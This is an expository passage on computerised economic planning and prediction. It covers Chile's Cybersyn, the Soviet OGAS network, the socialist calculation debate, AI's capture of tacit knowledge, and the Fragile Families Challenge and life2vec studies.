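Beer wanted a small computer in every factory, but Chile had none and could not afford to import them. The state computing company owned four mainframes and could spare time on only one. The team therefore relied on telex machines, typewriters that send text to each other over telephone lines or radio links. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, bought in the 1960s and never installed. Beer called the result real-time control, but each firm could send its figures only once a day.

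Engineers visited the factories, drew flow charts of how materials moved through them, and picked a few quantities to report, such as stocks of raw material and the output of any process likely to cause a bottleneck. Medina puts the number at about five per plant, and Beer at ten or a dozen. The engineers also recorded absenteeism as a rough measure of morale.

The program compared each day's actual figure with two others that the engineers had agreed with the factory. Capability is what the plant could do now with its existing means, and potentiality is what it could do if somebody removed the constraints on it. Suppose a cement works produces 60 tonnes in a day, could produce 80, and could reach 100 with a better kiln:

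- productivity = actual ÷ capability = 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80
- performance = productivity × latency = 0.60

A plant can work on low productivity right away, but it needs investment to raise low latency. Because the ratios have no units, one program could handle figures from both a cement works and a fish cannery.

### The program that looked for changes

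Daily figures fluctuate, and one bad day may mean nothing, so a program called Cyberstride had to pick out the changes that mattered. Beer's contractors in London, the consultants Arthur Andersen, had already chosen a method when one of them found a new forecasting paper by the statisticians Harrison and Stevens. Beer stayed up all night reading it, and the next day they switched to its method.

The new method considered several explanations of the data at once and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each with every new reading. Suppose the cement works reports productivity of 0.75, 0.76, 0.74 and then 0.60. The last reading could be a one-off accident, a drop to a new level or the start of a decline. If the next reading is 0.75, an accident becomes the most likely explanation. A reading of 0.61 would suggest a new level, and 0.50 would suggest a decline. The program became more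 sensitive whenever it detected a change and discarded readings that stayed within the normal range.

A temporary version of the program produced its first printout in March 1972. Running it routinely was harder because each series of figures needed its own tuning, and in May eight series took a week. By July the program was processing thirty indicators, about as many as three factories would supply by Beer's count. Delays on the first mainframe exceeded 48 hours until the team moved to a less busy one.

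Estimates of the share of state industry that took part in Cybersyn differ widely. Beer writes in one place that about 60 per cent of state enterprises belonged to the system in October 1972, and in another that it covered about 70 per cent of the state-run economy. Medina uses Allende's May 1973 report to Congress, which puts the share at 26.7 per cent of nationalised firms, accounting for half the sector's revenue. The lower figure is easier to believe, since it is later and Allende had no reason to understate it to a hostile Congress. Beer may have counted firms that had a telex link but no working indicators, and he admits that many data series were not yet calibrated.

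### The simulator and the operations room

Cyberstride made only short-term forecasts, so the team began building a simulator called Checo, for "Chilean economy", to study longer-term questions. Beer rejected input–output tables, the method Soviet-bloc planners favoured, as too static for a country trying to change its economic structure. By September 1972 Checo had experimental models of national income, inflation and foreign exchange, but the team did not want anyone to rely on them. Beer thought the main problem was the official statistics, which were out of date by different amounts. He planned to feed Checo data from Cyberstride every day and rerun a ten-year forecast each time, but this never happened.

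He did use the results in one argument. They suggested that the economy would deteriorate faster than investment in copper could pay off, so he looked for exports that would earn money sooner, including wine and fishmeal. None of those deals came through.

People remember Cybersyn's operations room because it looked like a science fiction film set. Seven swivel chairs stood in a hexagonal room ten metres across, with screens on the walls and large buttons in the armrests. The buttons called up slides from back projectors, but somebody had to change the warning displays by hand. Beer chose buttons so that workers' committees could use the room without typing. He also said that they would remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery", which suggests that he expected the room's users to be men.

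### Requisite variety, and why a problem stays in the factory

If every factory sent every problem to Santiago, the ministry would have more than it could handle. Beer based his solution on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which ties a regulator's success to the number of responses it has. Ashby proves the law with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player chooses a row in a table, which represents a disturbance. The other sees the choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no letter appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

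Take 12 kinds of disturbance and 3 responses. The first four rows might look like this:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b | c |
| 2 | c | **a** | b |
| 3 | b | c | **a** |
| 4 | **d** | e | f |

The second player wants as few different outcomes as possible, and can get *a* three times by changing the response each time. By row 4, *a* has appeared in every column and cannot appear again, so the player has to accept a different outcome. Each outcome can appear only once in each of the three columns, so 12 rows need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes, and a less favourable table could require more. To get the same outcome in every row, the player would need 12 responses.

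Some disturbances do no harm even if nobody responds, such as a late coal delivery to a factory with a month's supply in its yard. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference article, subtracts this buffering from the variety the regulator must handle. If stocks let each outcome appear twice in a column, the minimum in the example falls from four to two.

Ashby pointed out that his law describes how a table can be arranged, so no new machine can get around it. A faster computer helps only if it gives the regulator more responses, or enough warning to use those it already has.

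Beer wanted problems to be handled where there were the most ways of dealing with them. If a rock crusher broke in the far north, the people working beside it could repair it, borrow a part or change the shifts, while a minister could do very little. When Cyberstride detected a change, it was therefore to warn only the factory's own management, which had an agreed recovery time to fix the problem. If the figure was still abnormal after that, a warning would go to the enterprise, then to its sector committee, and eventually to the minister. Beer called this an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If the factories sent 1,000 figures in a day, 20 of them triggered warnings and the factories fixed 18 in time, only two problems would go up to the next level.

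Ashby's law explains why the centre cannot handle everything, but it does not determine how long the recovery time should be. Somebody has to choose that number, and the factory's freedom depends on it. If the time is zero, the same telexes and program produce a completely centralised system. Beer saw that the arrangement "could become oppressive" at this point, and told the engineers to agree each recovery time with the workers' committees.

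The rule was one piece of his viable system model, a general plan for any organisation that can survive in a changing environment. It has five functions: the units that do the work (System 1), co-ordination between them (System 2), day-to-day management of the whole (System 3), planning for the future (System 4), and overall direction (System 5). Each working unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so the model describes a factory, the enterprise it belongs to, the sector above that, and so on up to the state. Beer sketched the model for Allende in November 1971. He had meant the top box for the president, but when he reached it, Allende leaned back and said "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

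### A dial for the public

Beer applied the same reasoning to democracy. He argued that television let a government address everyone daily, while the public could answer only at elections. He distrusted opinion polls because whoever writes the questions limits the answers. He proposed a dial that viewers could turn during a broadcast to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction. A meter would add up the settings and show the result to both the public and the politicians in the studio.

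His son built ten of these dials. About fifteen people from the project tried them out on a lecturer and quickly learned to rig the system, plotting to alternate approval and disapproval to confuse him. The team also prepared a trial in a factory, but the government fell before it took place.

Nosthoff and Maschewski argue in *Zwischen Science-Fiction und Science Fact* that the scheme reduced political expression to happy or unhappy and left no room for reasons. This is a good objection even on Beer's own terms, because the dial would have made the public's answer much faster but carried very little of the variety he wanted to restore. If the needle dropped during a speech about bread, the government could not tell whether people wanted cheaper bread, fairer rationing or a different speaker.

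The parts of the project got about this far:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network (Cybernet) | Carry figures and messages | Working from March 1972; the only part the government used regularly |
| Statistical program (Cyberstride) | Flag unusual changes | Ran for some of the firms |
| Simulator (Checo) | Try out policies | Experimental models only |
| Operations room | Give decision-makers a shared view | Prototype ready in January 1973; never in service |
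| Citizens' dials | Signal approval | Ten prototypes and one small trial |

### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against a plan for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and the strike threatened to bring the government down. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines, and the government extended the network beyond industry. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open, where there was fuel and which trucks were free. Officials used them to decide where to send supplies. Gustavo Silva, who handled energy at CORFO, told Medina that officials had used the network to co-ordinate 200 trucks on the government's side against 40,000 striking drivers.

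People did this work by reading messages and answering them. The mainframe plays no part in Medina's account of the strike. Cyberstride looked for unusual changes in factory figures, which doesn't help anyone find a way round a roadblock, and its permanent version did not produce a printout until 11 November. The strike is therefore good evidence for the value of fast communication, but it provides almost none about computer control.

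It is also hard to say how much the telexes mattered. The people who credit them had built or run the network, and no one can know how the government would have managed with telephones. The network plausibly let officials get more use out of a very small fleet, but it did not settle the dispute. The government survived, but three senior military men joined Allende's cabinet as part of the strike's resolution.

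The network had a more lasting use afterwards. CORFO staff compiled a daily report on production, transport and trouble spots, which was carried by hand to the presidential palace. A telex network and some clerks were enough to cut the age of the figures from six months to several days.

When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the telexes once more showed which roads were open and which trucks were available. But opponents were now attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running, and by mid-August 20 people had died. The government could see the problem almost as it happened but lacked the means to stop it.

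### Who gained power?

The Chilean press found out about Cybersyn at the start of 1973. The news magazine *Ercilla* ran an article about Mr Beer's "big brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. Abroad, *New Scientist* and the radical magazine *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, called the concept "beastly", though he refused to believe that anyone could have built it in a few months.

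Beer replied that there was one computer in Santiago because Chile could not afford more, and that it was meant to give computing power to the workers' committees. A factory could add any indicator without revealing what the indicator measured. Higher levels would get summaries, and would hear about a particular plant only if it had not fixed a problem in the time allowed. Allende had asked for a decentralising system that gave workers a part, although he had also said that companies would "have to conform to the Government's planning".

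Medina's evidence conflicts with Beer's account of how the system worked. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office received the factories' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer, and sent the results to CORFO without telling the interventors. If that was the normal practice, the most important safeguard in the design did not operate, because CORFO saw the warning before the factory had a chance to fix the fault or point out that the figure was wrong.

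Workers had little say in the models either. Engineers were supposed to draw them up with the workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He feared the result would be more bureaucracy.

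The Cybersyn team had trouble getting managers to send their figures at all, so the system did not amount to Big Brother. At MADEMSA, an appliance maker, employees used the indicators to work out bonuses, and the interventor thought this motivated them. When he left, the firm dropped Cybersyn. A manager could evidently stop the system in his own factory by losing interest in it, which limited central power but gave the workers no control.

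The more serious worry was who might run the system later. Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, concludes that the Chilean leadership was not hostile to political freedom or democracy. That seems fair to Allende, but it is a judgement about the people in office, who could be replaced. Beer himself warned in April 1973 that if others took his tools without the rest of the design, "they could become instruments of oppression". The military governments of Brazil and the apartheid government of South Africa had already asked him for similar systems. According to Beer, Chilean opposition politicians also wrote to congratulate him on the design, leaving out the part about workers.

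### Technical limits and political ones

Better equipment would have removed many of the project's difficulties. The queue for the mainframe, the once-a-day reports, the slow tuning and the hand-operated displays all resulted from too little computing power. These difficulties also had a political side, since Chile was short of foreign currency partly because the United States had cut its aid and used its influence to block credit.

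The choice of what to measure was a separate weakness. Cybersyn tracked materials and finished goods through factories, while the government's worst troubles were inflation, shortages, hoarding, strikes and the loss of foreign credit. The team could have added indicators for some of these, but measuring hoarding doesn't give a government a new way to stop it, and Ashby's law requires a sufficient range of responses. After the October strike, Flores still thought Cybersyn useful but no longer believed it could deal with problems of this size. Beer instead proposed extending cybernetics to distribution and consumption. Events supported Flores, and Beer later conceded that his model could not adequately represent the changes of the Allende years.

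Cybersyn failed to involve workers largely because it lacked time for training and engineers who were willing to listen to people on the shop floor. Computers had little to do with it, since Beer's team had planned simple versions of the operations room for the factories, using blackboards, which were widely available in Chile, instead of screens.

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. The armed forces overthrew him three days later, and he died in the palace that afternoon. Officers tried several times to understand Cybersyn, then gave up and had the room dismantled.

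## The Soviet OGAS network, and whether computers can plan an economy

Cybersyn used only a few figures from each factory and a share of one mainframe. A much larger system might have suited the Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly all industry and already told it what to produce. Gosplan, the state planning committee, did most of its calculations by hand. For each important material, its staff drew up a balance sheet of expected supplies and users' needs, then adjusted the figures until the two sides roughly matched. If they raised the target for steel, the steelworks needed more coal, and the mines then needed more machinery, which was made of steel. The staff rarely had time to work through more than a few rounds of these knock-on changes.

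### Glushkov's plan

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began planning a national computer network in 1962. Cybernetics was in favour by then. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of scientists had published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just in time for a Party congress.

Glushkov's design, OGAS (from the Russian for "all-state automated system"), had three levels. A centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 centres in other large cities, and these would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Factories would report their output, stocks and labour, and the centres would compute plans and send them back. Moscow would decide who could use the network, but authorised users could then contact each other directly. Mamali (2017) describes OGAS as a nervous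 system for the nation, an image similar to the one in the title of Deutsch's book.

Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost at least 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised a return of 100 billion. He warned the leadership that building it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Nobody had built anything similar, so the promised return was little more than a guess.

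### Why nobody built it

An army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had already lost his post and his Party membership after making a similar proposal. In a 1959 letter, he suggested that civilian planners share a network of military computing centres, and criticised the defence ministry's use of computers.

Glushkov had better protection but many rivals. The Central Statistical Administration already collected the country's economic figures and saw no need for another body to do so. Gosplan had its own claim to run the network. *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how Party and government agencies debated and revised the proposals.

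The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, took up the plan on 1 October 1970 in Stalin's former office. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) reprints the start of this scene from Benjamin Peters's history, *How Not to Network a Nation*. By Glushkov's account, the two most powerful men, Brezhnev and Kosygin, were away, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition. Garbuzov had visited a poultry farm where a computer controlled lights and music to make the hens lay more eggs, and he suggested starting with projects like that. The Politburo approved systems for individual ministries and enterprises but put off the national network. The ministries then bought computers that often could not exchange data with other ministries' computers.

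Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the failure of OGAS on infighting and unregulated competition between institutions. On this view, technical backwardness can't explain the failure, because the Soviet military had working computer networks. Peters even thinks the administration had "too much, not too little flexibility" (quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*), since managers could push in so many directions at once. The economists' institute in Moscow, a natural ally of OGAS, gave up on networking and turned to mathematical models of single enterprises.

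The ministries' behaviour after 1970 is good evidence for this, because they had money for computers and spent it on separate systems. But the military networks prove less than Peters suggests. An air-defence network tracks a few kinds of object and gets the best machines, so its success doesn't show that the country could have equipped 20,000 civilian sites. ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, is also an imperfect comparison, because it started in 1969 with four research sites and nobody had to give up control of a budget or statistics to join. Some of the best stories about the Politburo meeting also come from Glushkov, who lost the argument there and may not be impartial.

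Institutions probably stopped OGAS, at least in the form Glushkov wanted, but that doesn't tell us whether it would have worked. Ministers and officials had the power to stop it, and they used that power partly to protect their own control over information, while Soviet consumers, who had to live with the plan, had no say.

### Planning as an optimisation problem

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, a planner can't tell whether a railway would be a better use of steel than a dam.

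In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a partial answer while helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines. He developed the method now called linear programming, which finds the plan with the highest total value that stays within the available resources.

Suppose a factory has 1,200 kilograms of wool and 1,100 hours of labour. A coat takes 3 kilograms and 4 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour. The planner has to choose numbers of coats and blankets so that:

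- 3 × coats + 2 × blankets is at most 1,200 (wool)
- 4 × coats + 1 × blankets is at most 1,100 (labour)

The planner also has to decide how much a coat is worth compared with a blanket. The best plan depends on the answer:

| Value of one coat | Best number of coats | Best number of blankets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 blanket | 0 | 600 |
| 2 blankets | 200 | 300 |
| 5 blankets | 275 | 0 |

The calculation also produces a kind of price for each resource, which economists call a shadow price. In the middle row, an extra kilogram of wool would raise the factory's output by the value of 0.4 blankets, and an extra hour of labour by the value of 0.2. A planner can use these prices to compare a use of wool with a use of labour without a market for either, which Mises thought impossible. But somebody has to supply the resource figures, the production methods and the value of a coat from which the shadow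 prices are calculated.

### How long would the calculation take?

The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing separately. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi used that number to ask how long a computer would need to plan such an economy. With the best methods then known to have a guaranteed running time, computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so doubling the variables makes the calculation about 11 times longer.

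If 1,000 goods take one second, then 12 million goods, or 12,000 times as many, take 12,000 to the power 3.5 seconds, which is about 6 million years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting point, though. Shalizi noted that in 2012 commercial software on a desktop computer could already solve problems with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, which he generously counted as one second. But the plan has to treat each product in each place as a separate variable, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With only 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and one second becomes about 1,000 years.

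Some Soviet economists hoped to avoid this by computing only prices and letting enterprises trade at them. Shalizi replies that, as far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who favour socialist planning, think such estimates rest on bad methods. As P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* summarises their reply, most goods are not used to make most other goods; steelmakers, for example, don't use yogurt. A table of which products go into which others is therefore nearly all zeros, which a computer can skip.

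A computer can also reach the answer in rounds. Suppose users want 100 tonnes of steel, each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment. The first 100 tonnes of steel require 50 tonnes of coal, which require 5 more tonnes of steel, which require 2.5 more tonnes of coal. The additions soon become tiny, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. Gosplan's clerks worked the same way but had to stop after a few rounds, while a computer can keep going.

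With 12 million products, 100 direct inputs for each and 20 rounds, the calculation takes 24 billion small steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in 24 seconds. With 12 billion combinations of product and place, the calculation would take under seven hours on a machine with enough memory.

Shalizi replies in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that this method solves an easier problem. It adds up the inputs for a plan somebody has already chosen, with one fixed way of making each product, so it can't be used to choose between coats and blankets, or between making electricity from coal and from gas. He is right about that, and he acknowledges that Cockshott's later papers state the full problem properly.

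However, the full problem has also become much easier to solve since 2012. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested a newer method on eleven very large linear programs. The biggest, which gives a lower bound on the length of a tour of 100 million stars, has 1.18 billion variables. One machine solved it in 21 hours, and the solution obeyed the constraints almost exactly and was provably close to the best possible. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 504 seconds on eight graphics processors to solve a problem with 126 million variables, which involved routing many goods through a network.

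These results seem to weaken two of Shalizi's reasons for pessimism. He thought accepting a slightly worse plan would save little time, but this trade-off is central to Applegate and colleagues' method. He also doubted that many processors could easily share such a problem, but Li and colleagues' eight processors were nearly six times as fast as one.

A plan with 12 billion variables is about ten times the size of the star problem. If the time grew in proportion to size, one machine would need about nine days. If it grew as size to the power 3.5, the machine would need about eight years. Both figures assume that planning an economy is about as easy for its size as planning a tour of the stars, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Applegate and colleagues failed to solve three of their eleven problems within six days, including one with only 18 million variables. Real production also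 has fixed costs, which break the assumptions of linear programming and can make a problem far harder. A flight, for example, needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. Even so, a government could now reasonably attempt a simplified form of the calculation, which was once hopeless.

Some recent arguments still hold that computers cannot plan an economy. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) estimate that one of the fastest supercomputers would need 108,529 years to distribute 373 million products among 8.2 billion consumers. They assume that a person's wish for each product depends on the quantity of every other product, so the calculation must cover an enormous number of product pairs. If it depended on only 100 other products, as the wish for a bat depends on having a ball, the same arithmetic would give about eleven days. They acknowledge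 that Cockshott and Cottrell would leave consumer goods to a market of some kind, so planners under that proposal would not need to do this calculation.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) goes further. It restates Mises's question as a formal problem, whether some allocation in a given economy achieves a given objective, and proves the problem undecidable, so no single procedure can answer correctly for every economy the axioms allow. The proof doesn't rule out a good plan for one particular economy, just as programmers can show that a particular program will finish even though no method can do so for all programs.

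### Whose values go into the plan?

A faster computer would not have determined what the factory's coats were worth. Kantorovich avoided the question by asking planners to fix the proportions in advance, say three blankets for every coat, and then producing as many sets as possible. But to choose those proportions, planners still had to decide what a coat was worth relative to a blanket.

With millions of products, nobody has a considered opinion about most of the choices. Citizens could vote on a summary, such as more housing and fewer tanks, but officials would still have to decide the details. Shalizi points out that those details depend on values too. For example, officials would have to choose how many flats will have lifts, which matters a lot to people who can't climb stairs.

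Markets have this problem too. They give more weight to people with more money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger. Shalizi is as critical of this as he is of planning, but he thinks no rival design has matched the feedback that markets provide. When a product doesn't sell, its maker finds out, and the effects spread to suppliers without anyone having to track them. Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal keeps part of this, because people would spend labour tokens in shops and planners would see what sold. Planners would get less help with hospitals, defence or research, which people don't buy in shops.

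### Hayek and the knowledge nobody collects

Friedrich Hayek, a former student of Mises, moved the argument from calculation to information. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he wrote that the economic problem depends on knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains that much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows about a half-empty vessel leaving on Thursday, but it would have sailed before planners in the capital found out.

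Hayek thought prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. In his example, if a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. People everywhere then use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know what happened.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already suggested in the 1930s that planners could imitate this by having a board set prices, raise them where shortages appeared and lower them where goods piled up. This is a feedback loop, much like a thermostat, and it needs no giant calculation. But it takes time, and it works better for standard goods such as coal than for a machine that a factory orders once. Hayek also doubted that managers could report their lowest costs, because firms often discover these only under pressure from a competitor.

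In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) treat prices as a telecommunications system and ask how much information it loses. It loses a lot, since a buyer can't tell from a higher tin price whether a mine has flooded for a week or closed for good, while a planner with the mine's report would know. Some of what Hayek called local knowledge, such as the fact that a ship is half empty, is easy to transmit today and can appear in a database within seconds.

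Unspoken knowledge is harder to collect. An experienced machinist may hear that a bearing is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to make a choice. A family may not know how much it would pay for a warmer flat until it sees the price and has to decide.

A simulation can easily hide this difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner scored 0.10 and the better market 0.27, where lower is better. But the planner could use the full table of production methods, which gave it much of the knowledge that Hayek said planners would lack. The firms could not use the table, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero lists these problems and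 does not treat the result as evidence that planning is better.

### Managers who report on themselves

Soviet planners also depended on figures from people who had to answer for those figures. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) gives the invented example of a Soviet manager with a quota to meet, who will prefer ten million defective products to 9,999,999 excellent ones.

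In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Party chief of Ryazan province, promised to triple the meat it delivered to the state within a year. Officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding animals, took livestock from households and bought meat in other provinces. Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tonnes, and the state gave Larionov one of its highest honours. The next year the province delivered only about 30,000 tonnes, because it had destroyed much of its herd.

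If OGAS had compared meat deliveries with herd counts and purchases from neighbouring provinces, it might have exposed the fraud within weeks, because false figures are harder to maintain when they have to agree with many other records. But Khrushchev wanted to overtake the United States in meat production and had publicly praised Ryazan's promise, so an official with the true figures would have needed some courage to report them.

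Managers also had reason to hide some of their factory's capacity from planners, because a factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year. Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners. Audits and penalties can help, but they require inspectors who know the factory well and have no reason to go along with the lie.

### The Chinese debate over big data

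In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, revived the hope that computers could help plan an economy. He predicted that planning would grow over the next thirty years because, he said, data now works like an X-ray machine for the economy. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes him in translation as saying "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market".

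Ma's companies had a detailed record of what hundreds of millions of people bought. The economist Zhang Weiying saw a paradox in using it to replace the market. He said big data comes from countless spontaneous actions and would disappear if everyone followed government decrees (quoted by the Cafe Hayek blogger DBx, 2025). If a plan decided what was in the shops, purchase records would mostly show what the plan supplied, rather than what people chose at prices sellers were free to change.

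Zhang's objection is strongest against a plan that replaces all buying and selling. It is weaker against one that keeps shops and uses their sales figures, as Cockshott and Cottrell propose. Xu Chenggang, another economist, went further in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial intelligence, the industrial revolution and institutions", 2018). He distinguished hard data, which people can measure and pass on, from soft data, which they can't, and argued that abolishing markets would also remove the incentives behind innovation.

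Ma's supporters tend to want something milder than Gosplan. In *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, Wang and Li (2017) propose that state-led internet platforms guide the market. They accept that more data without new institutions would differ little from the computers of the 1950s. In *市场型计划经济*, He (2023) imagines a "market-typed planned economy" in which firms have complete information, but expects it to have no practical importance for a long time. Neither proposal depends on the administrative records that China uses for policing and social credit.

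### What language models can capture

Since 2018, AI has changed most in how it handles Xu's soft data. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. In their model of a company, AI turns some of the local managers' unspoken knowledge into something headquarters can own, and lets headquarters process more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

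Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of call-centre workers shows how knowledge can move in this way. Some workers received an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best performers. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that workers who got the assistant in their fifth month were solving about 3.2 problems an hour by their tenth, against about 2.6 for those without it. The best workers may never have been able to explain what they did, but the model learned enough of it from their conversations to help others. Today's models could extract much more than the early one used in the study.

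A call centre is close to an ideal case, though, because it records every conversation and soon learns whether the customer's problem is solved. Current models can do something similar with repair logs, emails and complaints, which no planning office has ever had the staff to read. They can also process people's reasons, which Beer's dials left out. For example, a model could sort a million written replies to a speech by objection.

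Models can't learn from what nobody has recorded. A model could learn to detect a bad bearing by its sound, as a machinist does, if somebody installed microphones and recorded which bearings failed. What a family would pay for a warmer flat is harder to learn, because the model can only estimate a choice the family hasn't made. The estimate may be good for familiar products but poor for new ones, since past behaviour offers little guidance about them.

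Companies that centralise also have an advantage over a national planner because they can buy and sell at outside prices, and profit gives them a fairly clear target. A retailer can use AI to work out whether to open a warehouse because the land, the lorries and the goods all have prices that the retailer didn't set. A state that planned everything would have to produce those numbers itself.

People may also stop sharing what they know once they see how headquarters uses it. An AI agent, a system that can use tools to carry out a long task without step-by-step direction, could interview every foreman in the country each week. But if a foreman admits that his workshop could produce a fifth more, headquarters may raise next year's target by that amount, so he has the same reason to keep quiet as a Soviet manager had.

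## The Fragile Families Challenge: how well records predict a person's life

Economic planners have to predict what factories can make and what millions of people will want. Schools, welfare offices and courts often need to predict what will happen to one particular person. Simulmatics worked with types of voter and never tried to make predictions about individuals. In 2017 sociologists at Princeton University organised a competition to test whether thousands of facts about each person would make such predictions possible.

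### 160 teams and 4,242 families

The Fragile Families Challenge drew on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They had also questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the competing teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9.

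Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), material hardship, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers kept the final set of answers secret until the competition closed, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. By then 160 teams had submitted valid entries, using methods from simple regression to neural networks.

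The organisers scored each entry by its R-squared, the share by which a model reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. A score of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no improvement on that guess. Salganik and Edin (2024) report in *The unpredictability of life outcomes* that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even a model that scores 0.19 cuts the typical error by only 10 per cent.

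For comparison, an expert picked four variables for an ordinary regression: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. The regression did only slightly worse than the winning entries and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team predicted badly for the same few children. Matthew Salganik, who led the project, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he "must have thought that machine learning was somehow magic".

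He also said it was basically impossible to understand how the winning model for grades worked. This harmed nobody, because no office acted on the Challenge's predictions. In a welfare office it would matter a great deal, because a caseworker can check a four-variable model by hand, and a very small gain in accuracy doesn't seem worth losing that check.

A prediction with a low R-squared can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model flags a tenth of all families, and 20 per cent of those are evicted, against 4.4 per cent of the rest. Its R-squared would be only about 0.04, but the flagged families would include a third of all those evicted. A charity that pays off rent arrears would find this model useful. But if a landlord used it to reject tenants,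 four in five of the families turned away would not have been evicted.

Models also predicted most other outcomes in the study poorly. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03, and the median improvement over a single-variable regression was 0.01. The outcomes they predicted well were mostly things that last, such as the parents' marriage (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The child's sex and height for age at 9 predicted later height as well as the whole procedure did.

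### Whole countries in a database

A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, but Denmark and the Netherlands keep linked records on their whole populations, which approved researchers can use. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model trained on Danish job and health records. It treats each event in a life, such as a new job or a diagnosis, like a word in a text, and learns which events tend to follow which.

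Newspapers reported that life2vec could predict death with 78 per cent accuracy. That figure came from a test group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, so guessing at random would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. In the general population, far fewer people of that age die within four years. If 2 per cent do, and the model is right about 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who live, then among 1,000 people it would predict death for 16 of the 20 who die and for 216 of the 980 who survive.

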